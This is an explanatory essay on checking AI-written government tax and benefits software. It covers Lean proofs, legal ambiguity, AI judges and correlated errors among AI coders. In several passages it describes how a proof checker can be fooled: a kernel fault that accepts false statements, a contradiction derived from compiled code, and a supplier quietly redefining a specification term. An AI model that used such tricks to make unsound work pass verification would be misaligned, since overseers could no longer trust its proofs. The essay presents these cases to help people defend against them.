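Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C library that compresses data. According to de Moura, Claude first wrote a readable version in Lean and ran it on the library's existing tests, then proved several properties with little human guidance. When de Moura wrote, work was continuing on a faster version and a proof that it behaves the same as the readable one.

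The main theorem is that for every sequence of bytes *d* and every compression level *l*,

if size(*d*) < 1024³, then decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*

The theorem guarantees that compressing a file smaller than about 1.07 billion bytes and then decompressing it returns exactly the same file. The program may also work on larger files. De Moura explains that Claude chose the limit because it was enough to complete the proof. A later version of the theorem replaces this limit with a maximum output size that the user sets.

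The theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, with a matching "decompressor", would satisfy it. It also does not cover files produced by other programs or deliberately damaged. Claude's program passed zlib's tests, which are evidence on some of these points. For a tax office, a similar theorem could show that archived returns come back unchanged, but not that they were correct when they were archived.

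### What a proof depends on

A proof guarantees something about a running program only if everything in its *trusted base* is correct. This includes the specification, the proof checker, any assumptions in the proof, the compiler, the hardware and the *runtime*, which is supporting code that manages memory while the program runs.

The language model that wrote the program does not have to be trusted, because a separate program checks the proof. In Lean, that checker is the kernel, which De Moura describes as a few thousand lines of code, small enough for people to examine completely. A model can try thousands of bad proofs, and the kernel will reject them. De Moura also argues that the checker should not come from the company that supplies the AI, because that company would be certifying its own work.

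In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that the program obeys the recipient's rules. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient does not need to trust the supplier. One early use was for small programs that an operating system loaded into its own core to filter network traffic.

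A tax office could buy software in the same way. It would write the specification itself, receive the program and proof from a contractor, and run its own checker. It would also have to compare the specification in the delivered files with its own copy. Lwin gives an example from mathematics in which somebody redefines "greatest" to mean "belongs to the set", so the theorem looks the same but is much easier to prove. A contractor could do the same to "modified adjusted gross income" by redefining it as adjusted gross income.

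The office also has to make sure that the program it runs is the one it checked. Lwin's system computes a *digest*, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes, and accepts a proof only if the checked, reviewed and stored versions have the same digest. If a compiler then turns the program into machine instructions, the compiler remains in the trusted base.

### Bugs in proved software

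In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were in unproved code that connected the proved part to the network or the disk, and others were in the specifications or the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols.

The Lean version of zlib had a similar pattern of faults in 2026. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes having Claude attack it with more than 105 million generated inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere:

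- **In an unproved part:** A 156-byte archive file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The code that reads archives had no theorems about it.
- **In the tools:** A similar file made Lean's runtime reserve about 23 bytes of memory and then try to read far more data into them. Every Lean program that stored data in byte arrays depended on the same faulty code.

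The first bug is the more useful warning for a tax office, because returns arrive as files from outside. If the office proves only that the tax calculation matches its specification, a malformed file can still stop the system before the calculation begins.

Compiled code can also behave differently from the logical definition used in proofs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme request, the logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled function returned the whole original. Lean has an option that lets a proof use the results of compiled code, and researchers at the security company used it to prove that the same extracted text was both empty and not empty. Because any statement follows from a contradiction, they could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

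The Lean developers corrected the fault within five days. Before then, a cautious user could have detected the false proof, because Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one included the compiled result. Lwin's strict rule would have excluded the proof.

The kernel also had faults that year. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement, including false ones. Such a program also got past the comparison tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. A programmer would be unlikely to trigger the fault by accident, but a supplier who wanted to pass off faulty software might try to exploit it. A week earlier, the developers had fixed another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026).

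*Lean4Lean* (2024) recommends making a checker more trustworthy by testing it, having other people write independent versions, and proving it correct. Independent checkers have already caught errors. Several versions of the official kernel accepted a contradiction in Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, while checkers that derive the relevant rule themselves rejected it.

Using two checkers reduces the risk but does not remove it. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the July fault that let any statement through, but it had a different one. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel fault, showed that a single false proof could exploit both. The office should therefore keep its checkers up to date and recheck old proofs after a fix.

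Better tools help less with finding faults in specifications than faults in code, because a checker takes the specification as given. De Moura reports that a team verifying Rabia, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that two separate tools had missed. Ye and colleagues let models submit proofs that a specification in *Vero* was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had overlooked. Such proofs cannot expose a specification that can be satisfied but uses the wrong income.

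### What a tax or benefits office could prove

A complete proof that a program follows tax law would need a complete formal version of the law and somebody with the authority to decide what the unclear parts mean. An office can prove narrower properties without formalizing the whole law.

| Property | What the office would prove | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | Every valid return produces a result, without dividing by zero or running forever | The computer runs out of memory, or a file is not a valid return |
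| No contradictory outcomes | No household meets the conditions of two conflicting rules | The one rule that applies gives the wrong amount |
| Every case covered | Every household that the program accepts gets a decision | The form has no place for a fact that matters |
| No lost records | Every claim in the system appears exactly once among the decisions or the pending cases | A clerk never enters a claim |
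| Old and new versions agree | Both versions give the same result wherever the law has not changed | Both versions contain the same mistake |

Trying to prove that a program's rules never conflict can reveal contradictions before the program is in use. A Catala program stops when two conflicting exceptions apply, but without a proof, the conflict may go unnoticed until it affects a parent waiting for a payment. For the invented tax that Goutagny and colleagues use as an example, the proof attempt would fail and identify a low-income family with three children as a case where the rules conflict.

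The relations used in metamorphic testing can also be proved as theorems. A tool such as TenForty can check thousands of pairs of taxpayers to test that a higher modified income never raises the deduction cap, but a proof would cover all pairs.

Proving that no record disappears is likely to be harder. In *Vero*, specifications that required an output to account for every relevant input had the highest failure rate of any type, at 47.1%. Such a proof must cover the whole collection of claims and everything the program does to it, so examining one claim at a time isn't enough. An office that can't get such a proof can still count claims every night and compare the totals, which will reveal most losses after they happen.

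Agreement between versions is often the easiest property to specify, because the old program serves as the specification. De Moura suggests doing the same for new software by writing a simple, slow program that is obviously right and proving that the fast one matches it. The cap for married people who file separately is a small example. With *m* for modified adjusted gross income, the IRS worksheet computes

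½ × max(10,000, 40,000 − 0.30 × max(0, *m* − 250,000))

while the simpler rule without a final halving is

max(5,000, 20,000 − 0.15 × max(0, *m* − 250,000))

Half of the larger of two numbers equals the larger of their halves, so the two formulas agree for every income. An attempt to prove that the generated code matches the worksheet would fail because the code contains a halving error, and an income of $300,000 is one counterexample. If the office's old program had contained the same error, the two programs would have matched, and the error would have entered the new system despite a proof that they matched.

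## Unclear rules and decisions that need judgement

A proof that a benefits program matches its specification is worth little if nobody has settled what the law means. Denis Merigoux, one of Catala's designers, argues in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (2022) that this is the normal situation. He explains that legislators write a statute to record a compromise that all sides can refer to, which doesn't have to be precise enough for a machine. Whoever turns the statute into a program therefore has to fill the gaps.

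Some rules are unclear because of their grammar, such as an "and" or an "or" that a reader can group in two ways. Others are unclear because provisions conflict, for example when two articles set different amounts for the same thing. Better drafting can fix both problems. Terms such as "reasonable" are harder to deal with, and legislators often leave them vague on purpose. Somebody who disagrees with an agency's reading of such a term can argue for another in court until a judge decides, but software applies the reading its designer chose. The designer could offer the user a choice of readings, but each one costs money to build, and nobody can foresee them all.

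Some laws restrict only the outcome of a decision, without describing how to calculate it. A university, for example, may choose its students by almost any method, provided it does not discriminate. A reviewer therefore can't compare the university's software with the law line by line. She has to look at the decisions, usually all of them together, since one refusal rarely reveals discrimination. French law also requires universities to admit a minimum share of students with state scholarships, and the designers of the national admissions system, Parcoursup, built this into its algorithm. Other researchers later tried to prove that the code matched the published description of the algorithm, but technical difficulties stopped them from finishing.

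### Programmers' choices in French housing benefits

More than 5.5 million people in France receive housing benefits, which cost about €18 billion a year and are calculated in six different ways. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) set out to compare the official software with the law to find out what programmers had decided when turning the law into code. They found the older program's published code unreadable, and the benefits agency had not published the newer program's code. So they wrote their own version in the programming language Catala from 106 pages of statutes and regulations. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours coding together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours.

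*Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* reports that programmers' choices had spread into the forms that applicants fill in. One question asks for a date of conception, which is medical information, probably because it makes the calculation easier. The forms also simplify family circumstances in a way that could confuse applicants, and they treat one borderline case generously, possibly without anybody noticing. The paper sorts unnoticed choices into three types, which it calls imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization" (making something disappear from view).

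The regulations themselves contained mistakes. One gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another omitted a table of figures. The government corrected both in July 2022. Until then, a programmer who copied the text exactly would have used a figure almost eight times too high, and using the right one would have meant departing from the published law.

### Lawyers who encode the same law differently

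Lawyers also make different choices when they encode the same law, so programmers' lack of legal training does not fully explain such choices. *ICAIL 2021*, a blog post about a conference on AI and law, describes an experiment in which Alice Witt and her colleagues had three legally trained research assistants encode the same sections of the Australian Copyright Act over two weeks. The assistants had already worked together on a similar project.

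In the first week the coders worked without any contact, and their code was on average only 4% alike. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on the key terms, then separately encoded other sections of the Act, and the similarity rose to 58%. The experiment doesn't measure how much legal disagreement the meeting removed, because the sections were different and much of the gain probably came from using the same names for the same things. The coders still interpreted some provisions differently. Definitions elsewhere in the Act and earlier court decisions could have settled some of these differences, but others depended on facts that nobody could know when writing the code.

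Early coders of law expected to translate it literally, one clause at a time. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, report that researchers now question the value of literal translation and are trying other ways of interpreting the law they encode. The choice of interpretation can have large effects. Bae cites work by Coppola (2026) that applied competing readings of Italy's electoral law to the 2022 election. The readings produced different lists of elected deputies, one of which matched the official result.

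### Finding the cases on which two readings differ

If two people have each written a program for the same legal provision, a solver can search for facts on which the programs disagree. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) applied this idea to nine language models and ten provisions of EU law. Each model turned each provision into a tree of conditions that gives a yes-or-no answer to a question, such as whether the law prohibits a practice.

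One provision was Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that infer people's race from biometric data, such as images of their faces. The article has an exception whose grammar is unclear. Some models read it as covering any use in law enforcement, while others read it as covering law enforcement only if the data were lawfully acquired. Reduced to these two conditions, the readings are:

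exempt₁ = law enforcement

exempt₂ = law enforcement AND lawfully acquired

They give different answers exactly when

law enforcement AND NOT lawfully acquired

Real provisions have many more conditions, so the solver looks for the smallest sets of facts that guarantee two encodings will give different answers, whatever the other facts are. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine models, then turns some of these sets into short stories. In the story for Article 5, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from facial geometry. Four models' encodings prohibit the system, four permit it, and the ninth had no corresponding choice. Lawyers still disagree about the same exception. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while civil society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading. If a programmer had encoded this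 article for a police force, where she put a bracket could have decided which reading the software applied.

Vernie and Grabmair compared 304 pairs of encodings that had enough concepts in common. About half the pairs were logically equivalent. Among the rest, the number of disagreements varied by a factor of more than a thousand, and structural similarity had almost no relation to how often two encodings disagreed. A reviewer who reads two encodings and finds them similar has therefore learned little about whether they decide cases the same way.

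The researchers grouped disagreements that had the same cause and kept one case from each group, up to 25 per provision. This left 148 cases across all ten provisions, which a lawyer could read in about 12 hours at five minutes each. She would need 3,100 hours for CUTECat's tests of French housing benefits. The solver's cases take far less time because it produces them only where encodings disagree.

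Some cases exposed plain mistakes. EU law protects consumers against unfair contract terms that they had no chance to negotiate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 treated a term as non-negotiated only if the company had drafted it in advance and failed to prove that the customer had negotiated it, when either condition should have been enough. The comparison exposed this error because other models had encoded the rule correctly. But Kimi and another model, GLM-5.1, both left out the other reasons a term can count as non-negotiated, and comparing those two could not reveal a mistake they shared.

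### Sending the question to someone who can answer it

A solver can also show how much is at stake when a lawyer already suspects that a provision has two meanings. Sarah Lawsky, a professor of tax law, found two readings of section 121 of the US tax code, which covers home sales. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) describes a couple who sell their home after a year of marriage because the wife's place of work has changed. The husband has owned and lived in the house for long enough to exclude $250,000 of profit from tax. The wife has lived there for one of the two years required, so she can exclude half as much, which brings the total to $375,000. But the statute refers to the limit in either of two paragraphs, "whichever is applicable", and on another reading the couple can exclude $500,000. With a profit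 of $450,000, they would pay tax on $75,000 under the first reading and on nothing under the second.

The IRS has since adopted the first reading in a regulation. Yadamsuren and colleagues tested whether software could find the conflict in the statute. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found it with only one of three ways of asking. A Prolog program found it reliably, but the researchers already knew about the conflict and had written both readings into the program. Their method can map the consequences of a known ambiguity, but it can't discover one that nobody has thought of, as comparing independent encodings sometimes can.

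A language model that answers legal questions directly may hide such gaps. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a legal conclusion follows from a text and when the text leaves it open. The models often treated open questions as settled, apparently because they relied on assumptions that were not in the text. A solver working from a logical translation of the text left many more questions open. It can leave too many open if the translation omits something obvious, but a public office would usually prefer answering an unnecessary question to relying on a guess it doesn't know about.

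An office could combine these methods as follows:

1. Two or more teams or models encode a provision without seeing each other's work.
2. A solver finds cases on which the encodings disagree, and programmers group them by cause.
3. A lawyer reads one case from each group alongside the provision, the official guidance and any court decisions. If one encoding is simply wrong, the programmers correct it.
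4. If both readings are defensible, she sends the question to an official with authority to choose. The office publishes the choice and keeps it beside the code, so that anyone affected can challenge it.

The third step needs a lawyer because Vernie and Grabmair gave their models only the text of each provision, and consulting the guidance would resolve some of the disagreements. Records of past practice can also help, as companies' statements did with the disputed Korean provision, but they don't give anyone the authority to choose an interpretation.

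The weakest step may be matching the concepts in two encodings. Vernie and Grabmair used a language model for this and could check only that it gave consistent results. Suppose one programmer used adjusted gross income for the cap on the state tax deduction and another used modified adjusted gross income. If the language model treated these as one concept, the solver would find no disagreement and the mistake would go undetected.

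### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers distinguish *rules*, which settle in advance what counts as a breach, from *standards*, which leave this to whoever decides the case. "Drive no faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply. A rule therefore makes sense when the same situation comes up a million times, because the answer only has to be worked out once. Writing a rule for a situation that comes up twice a century would waste a legislature's time.

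The philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why nobody can replace every standard with rules. His best-known example is a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that such doubts will always arise because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they had not considered how much quiet to give up for children with toy cars, so reading the ban more carefully can't settle the question.

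Hart called this open texture, and it affects rules as well as standards. A programmer can replace "vehicle" with a list of banned machines, and her program will produce an answer in every case. If a delivery robot isn't on the list, the program will let it in, although nobody has decided to allow it. Terms in asylum and disability law raise the same problem with more at stake. Refugee status depends on whether a person has a "well-founded fear" of persecution, and no list could contain every threat that might justify such a fear.

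### One disability claim, step by step

The US Social Security Administration pays disability benefits to people who cannot do substantial work because of a medical condition that is expected to last at least a year or result in death. Suppose a 52-year-old warehouse worker who finished high school has injured his back, can't return to his old job and has no skills that he could use in another. The agency then consults a published table that combines age, education, work experience and the heaviest work a person can still do. The table classifies him as disabled if he can do only sedentary work, which involves lifting no more than 10 pounds, but not if he can do light work, which involves lifting up to 20 pounds.

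| Step | In this claim | What code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | His age, education, past jobs and medical history | Fetch the records and point out gaps or contradictions |
| Weighing credibility | He says he cannot lift a bag of groceries, but a doctor who examined him thinks he could lift 20 pounds | Store the official's finding and require her to give reasons |
| Applying an evaluative term | Whether he could do light work all day, week after week | Display the definition and past decisions |
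| Computing the result | The entry in the table, then the monthly payment | Do the whole step |

Code can take over the last step completely and much of the first. The outcome of this claim depends on the two steps in between. The man's pain doesn't appear on a scan, so the official has to judge how far to believe him. Then she has to predict what he could do over a full working week, which nobody has observed. A learned component could suggest answers to both questions, but the man might well dispute them. The hardest step in the German rule on hospital operations that Bae encoded also depended on a person's judgement.

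Software can affect even the steps it leaves to people. If the screen has one box for sedentary work and one for light work, the official has nowhere to record that the man manages light work on good days. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, warns that US federal agencies increasingly require officials to make decisions in digital systems, and that the design of these systems also affects what enters the record that courts later rely on. He calls this "invisible policymaking".

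Small rates of error in the findings add up. Suppose the program needs three findings from the official: that the man can't return to his old job, that he has no transferable skills, and that he can do only sedentary work. If each finding is right 95% of the time and errors in one are independent of errors in the others, the chance that all three are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

So about 14,000 in every 100,000 claims would have at least one wrong input, even if the code had no faults. For all three inputs to be right in 99% of claims, each finding would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

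The findings are unlikely to be fully independent. An official who wrongly disbelieves the man about lifting may also disbelieve him about his old job. If all the errors fell in the same claims, every input would be right in 95% of claims. A wrong input can also leave the result unchanged, because several combinations in the table lead to the same answer. But the number of wrong decisions still depends mainly on the accuracy of the findings, which checking the code cannot improve.

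### Consistency and discretion

People who want more explicit rules can point to how much officials' decisions vary. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales et al., 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain such a gap. The Social Security Administration introduced its table for a similar reason. Experts had previously testified in each case about what jobs a claimant could do, and critics complained that similar claimants got different results. The Supreme Court upheld the table in 1983.

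An explicit rule is also easier to contest. The man in the example can read the table before he applies. If he is refused, he can see which finding counted against him and bring evidence on that point. If the table is unfair, a newspaper or a member of Congress can show how it treats everyone in his position. He would have much less to argue with if the only reason given was that the official did not believe him.

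Officials who don't use algorithms often use rough rules anyway. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* examined waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for school funding in the US. In both, people choose which attributes count, divide continuous measures such as income into bands, and decide by hand how much priority each band gets. In such programmes, the realistic alternative to a rule in code is the same kind of rule on paper, which is harder to test.

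One argument for discretion is that rules fit some people badly. If the man were 49 and could do only sedentary work, the table would classify him as not disabled, even though turning 50 would not change the condition of his back. The agency therefore forbids its officials to apply the age bands mechanically when someone is within a few months of an older band that would change the result. How many months are enough depends on the rest of the case, so the agency has qualified its rule with a standard that requires judgement. A program that used only dates of birth would be consistent, but it would deny benefits to some people the regulation is meant to help.

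An official can also ask a question that isn't on the form. She might learn that the man could lift 20 pounds on the day of the examination only because he had taken a painkiller that he can't take at work. She can take this into account even if the rule's drafters didn't foresee it. Because she can change her mind, the man can argue with her about what the law means as well as about the facts, which he can't do with a program.

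The two arguments apply to different steps of a decision. Consistency matters most where the same question comes up thousands of times and the facts are settled, as with the table, while officials most need discretion when they weigh evidence or meet something new. An office can therefore let the program compute a result and allow an official to depart from it if she gives written reasons. The office should count these departures, because a line of the program that officials override hundreds of times is probably wrong.

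### Experiments with language models as judges

A language model might apply a standard to unforeseen facts, as a person does, and still treat similar cases alike. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that we should accept an AI judge if its opinions are good enough, however it produces them. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average performers do the same tasks, and experts score the results without knowing who produced them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. On questions of law, the experts would score how persuasive each opinion is, but Volokh would use a different test for findings of fact.

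The comparison with average judges is fair, since they are the real alternative. Persuasiveness is a riskier measure, because a model could write an excellent opinion that rests on a false assumption about what the man with the back injury can lift, and a reader would have no way to tell.

More recent experiments have measured consistency directly. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a simulated war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and which side the precedent favoured. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of sympathy, while the judges were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. Changing the model's instructions did not make it behave more like the judges. Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reported that GPT-5 made no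 legal errors in a dispute over a car accident, where human judges had often departed from the law.

If sympathy should not affect an appeal, the model did better than the judges. But some people think part of a judge's job is to notice when the law is about to produce a harsh result. The experiments can't settle that disagreement, because they measure what the judges and models did, not what they should have done. The facts were also supplied in writing, so nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying. The experiments therefore only show how judges and models apply law to agreed facts, which is the least troublesome part of the disability claim.

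Consistency also has a drawback when one model decides every case. A human judge who wrongly distrusts people with back pain harms only the claimants whose cases that judge decides, but a model with the same bias harms every claimant with back pain. The office would have to find the fault in the pattern of decisions, after people had already lost their benefits, because reading the model's weights wouldn't reveal it.

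### Rewriting the law so that machines can apply it

Legislators could avoid these problems by no longer using vague terms. Since 2018, Danish ministries have had to design new bills so that agencies can administer them digitally, and the first principle they must follow is to use simple and clear rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that law must take a form that AI agents can conform to and that there must be a way to apply it at the moment each agent acts.

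In *Logique et linguistique de l'informatisation du droit*, Mélès quotes Lawsky's remark that tax law "has been formalized for years" through official forms and software, so the only question is how to formalize it. Lawsky adds that these forms and programs often oversimplify the law or get it wrong. Writing the precise version into the statute would at least let legislators see it and vote on it.

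A more precise rule for disability benefits would be less fair. Congress could replace the question of whether someone can do light work with a threshold that a machine can measure, such as a score from a spinal scan. Officials would then almost always agree. But some people with severe pain have ordinary scans and would lose their benefits, while some who work without difficulty have alarming scans and would qualify. The new rule would be easier to verify because it would test something other than the ability to work.

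More detailed rules could reduce these errors, and language models make such rules easy to write. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* suggests that AI could help legislators draft provisions for thousands of special cases. It mainly warns that powerful people would use this to get exactly what they want in each one. It uses the political scientist Amy McKay's term "microlegislation" for loopholes so small that readers may not notice them until they take effect. The number of special cases also grows quickly as conditions are added. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations, too many for any parliament to debate one by one.

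Faster drafting also would not make legislators agree sooner. According to the essay, they spend far more time bargaining over a law than writing it. A vague term often lets them pass a law they could not have agreed on in detail. If every term had to be computable, they would have to settle those details first or leave them to whoever wrote the code.

French housing benefits show how the second outcome can happen. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed ten officials in the ministries that supervise the benefits agency. They learned that engineers rather than lawyers write the regulations for calculating the benefit, and that the ministry rewrites a regulation if the agency says its software can't implement it. The supervising ministries can't see the agency's code and lack the expertise to check it. They set targets for improving the software, but the agency chooses them. To give these officials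 more independence, the researchers turned their Catala program into a simulator that explains each step of a calculation and links it to the law.

The solver comparison could also help legislators. Vernie and Grabmair suggest running it on a statute before and after an amendment to find unintended consequences. It could identify intended consequences too. If a parliament had both versions in code, its staff could list the kinds of people whose results would change and give the list to members before they voted.

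## Trusting code and tests written by AI systems

Once somebody has settled what a law means, a language model can write the program, the tests and the proofs faster than anyone can read them. De Moura gives the example of a C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents working in parallel. The agents wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks for less than $20,000. A reviewer who reads 1,000 lines a day would need 100 working days to read them all.

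Some programmers now practice *vibe coding*, in which they describe what the software should do, accept the code without reading it closely, and pass any error messages back to the model. This may be fine for a hobby project, but a tax office needs some other reason to trust code that its staff haven't read.

### Mistakes and security holes

How often AI-written code is wrong depends heavily on the model and the task, so no single figure describes it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems from programming contests. About 59% of the programs passed three basic tests, but roughly a third of those failed at least one of the remaining tests. The study excluded very easy and very hard problems and did not test the largest models, so the best current models would probably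 do better.

Code that works can also be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on features of open-source projects that human programmers had first written with a security hole and later repaired. The researchers removed each feature and asked the agents to write it again from a description that did not mention security. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the 186 tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure. Telling agents which kind of weakness to avoid made the code safer, but the share of solutions that worked fell by about 7 percentage points.

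These results show that passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that code is secure. A tax filing website could compute everyone's tax correctly and still let one taxpayer open another's return. The results don't show that agents write less secure code than people, because Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which a person had already failed. The original programmers would have scored zero for security on the same tasks.

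AI-generated software already in public use also has vulnerabilities. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 such applications and found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per application. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech project that had traced 74 publicly registered vulnerabilities to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026. Neither count measures how many vulnerabilities people would have left in the same software.

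In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for changes made by AI agents. Programmers later reversed changes by Anthropic's Claude Code 32% less often than changes by people, but they reversed those by OpenHands, an open-source agent, 34% more often. These rates may not reflect code quality, because a reversal only happens if somebody notices a problem, and agents may get easier work than people do. AI-written changes are also hard to find. Searching for Claude Code's account name found only 28,154 of the 850,157 changes that the researchers identified by combining several methods.

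A tax office has to measure the error rate of its own programs, because it can't use the rates from any of these studies. To do that, it needs tests that don't repeat the programs' mistakes.

### One misreading in three places

Han and colleagues print code that halves the deduction cap too early for married people who file separately. If a model with this misreading also writes the specification and the tests, the code will satisfy both.

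If the model misreads a rule like this 5% of the time, all three documents will be wrong and agree with one another 5% of the time. If three people each had a 5% chance of misreading the rule, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would misread it only one time in 8,000. Engineers once hoped to get this kind of protection by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote on each answer.

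*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simulated anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

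Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been unrelated, at least two programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Instead, at least two failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

The published counts show how little a vote could help. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 tests. Program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed all of those tests and 613 others. A majority vote among these two and program 3 would have failed at least the same 323 tests, making it no more reliable than program 8 alone. If the three programs' failures had been unrelated, the vote would have failed only about three tests in a million.

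Some of the shared mistakes came from geometry. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is not quite true when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of any problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which other researchers had already used and they themselves had corrected.

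### The same experiment with AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They produced 69 programs using combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. Among the million main tests, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed. About 115 would be expected if the programs' failures were unrelated.

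The most common mistake was again geometric. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger when the points are almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' models.

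Voting among three programs reduced failures on average, from 387 per million tests for a single program to 131. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that voting is useful. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all the failures, and a vote easily corrects a program that fails alone.

Most of the remaining failures were shared between programs. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and 5,406 of the 17,296 groups of three contain at least two of these programs. No group failed more than 419 times. If those 5,406 groups had each failed 419 times and no other group had failed at all, the average would be 131 failures per group, which is what the researchers measured. Voting therefore seems to have removed the failures caused by isolated mistakes, but almost none of those caused by the common one.

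### How much a vote of three is worth

Suppose each of three tax programs gets a proportion *p* of returns wrong. A majority vote is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, and we make the cautious assumption that two wrong programs always give the same wrong figure, the chance of a wrong vote is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* at 1%, each program alone gets 100 returns in 10,000 wrong, while the vote gets only about three wrong. But if some of each program's errors come from a misreading that all three share, the vote can't correct those errors.

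| Share of each program's errors common to all three | Wrong votes per 10,000 returns |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 50% | 51 |
| 90% | 90 |

Even if only a tenth of the errors are shared, the vote makes four times as many mistakes as it would if none were.

Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote among three programs written by language models achieved 43% of the improvement that unrelated failures would have given, and only 27% when one model had written all three. If a tax office's programs behaved the same way, a vote would leave about 58 wrong returns in 10,000, or 74 with a single model, compared with three if failures were unrelated. Asking a model to reason in steps or to look for an unusual solution made almost no difference. Even the most reliable pair of models was right less often when voting (97%) than the better model was alone (98%).

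Models also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

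The pattern also holds for legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. On the multiple-choice questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, but the majority answer was right only 84.3% of the time, because weaker models that shared a mistake could outvote it.

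It isn't clear whether better models will reduce this problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to agree on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models tended to fail different tests from programs written by other models. The first study looked at answers to questions and the second at code, which may explain the difference. If an office needs extremely low error rates, it can't settle this by testing its own programs, because joint failures would be too rare to measure. Butler and Finelli made this argument about safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, long before language models could write code.

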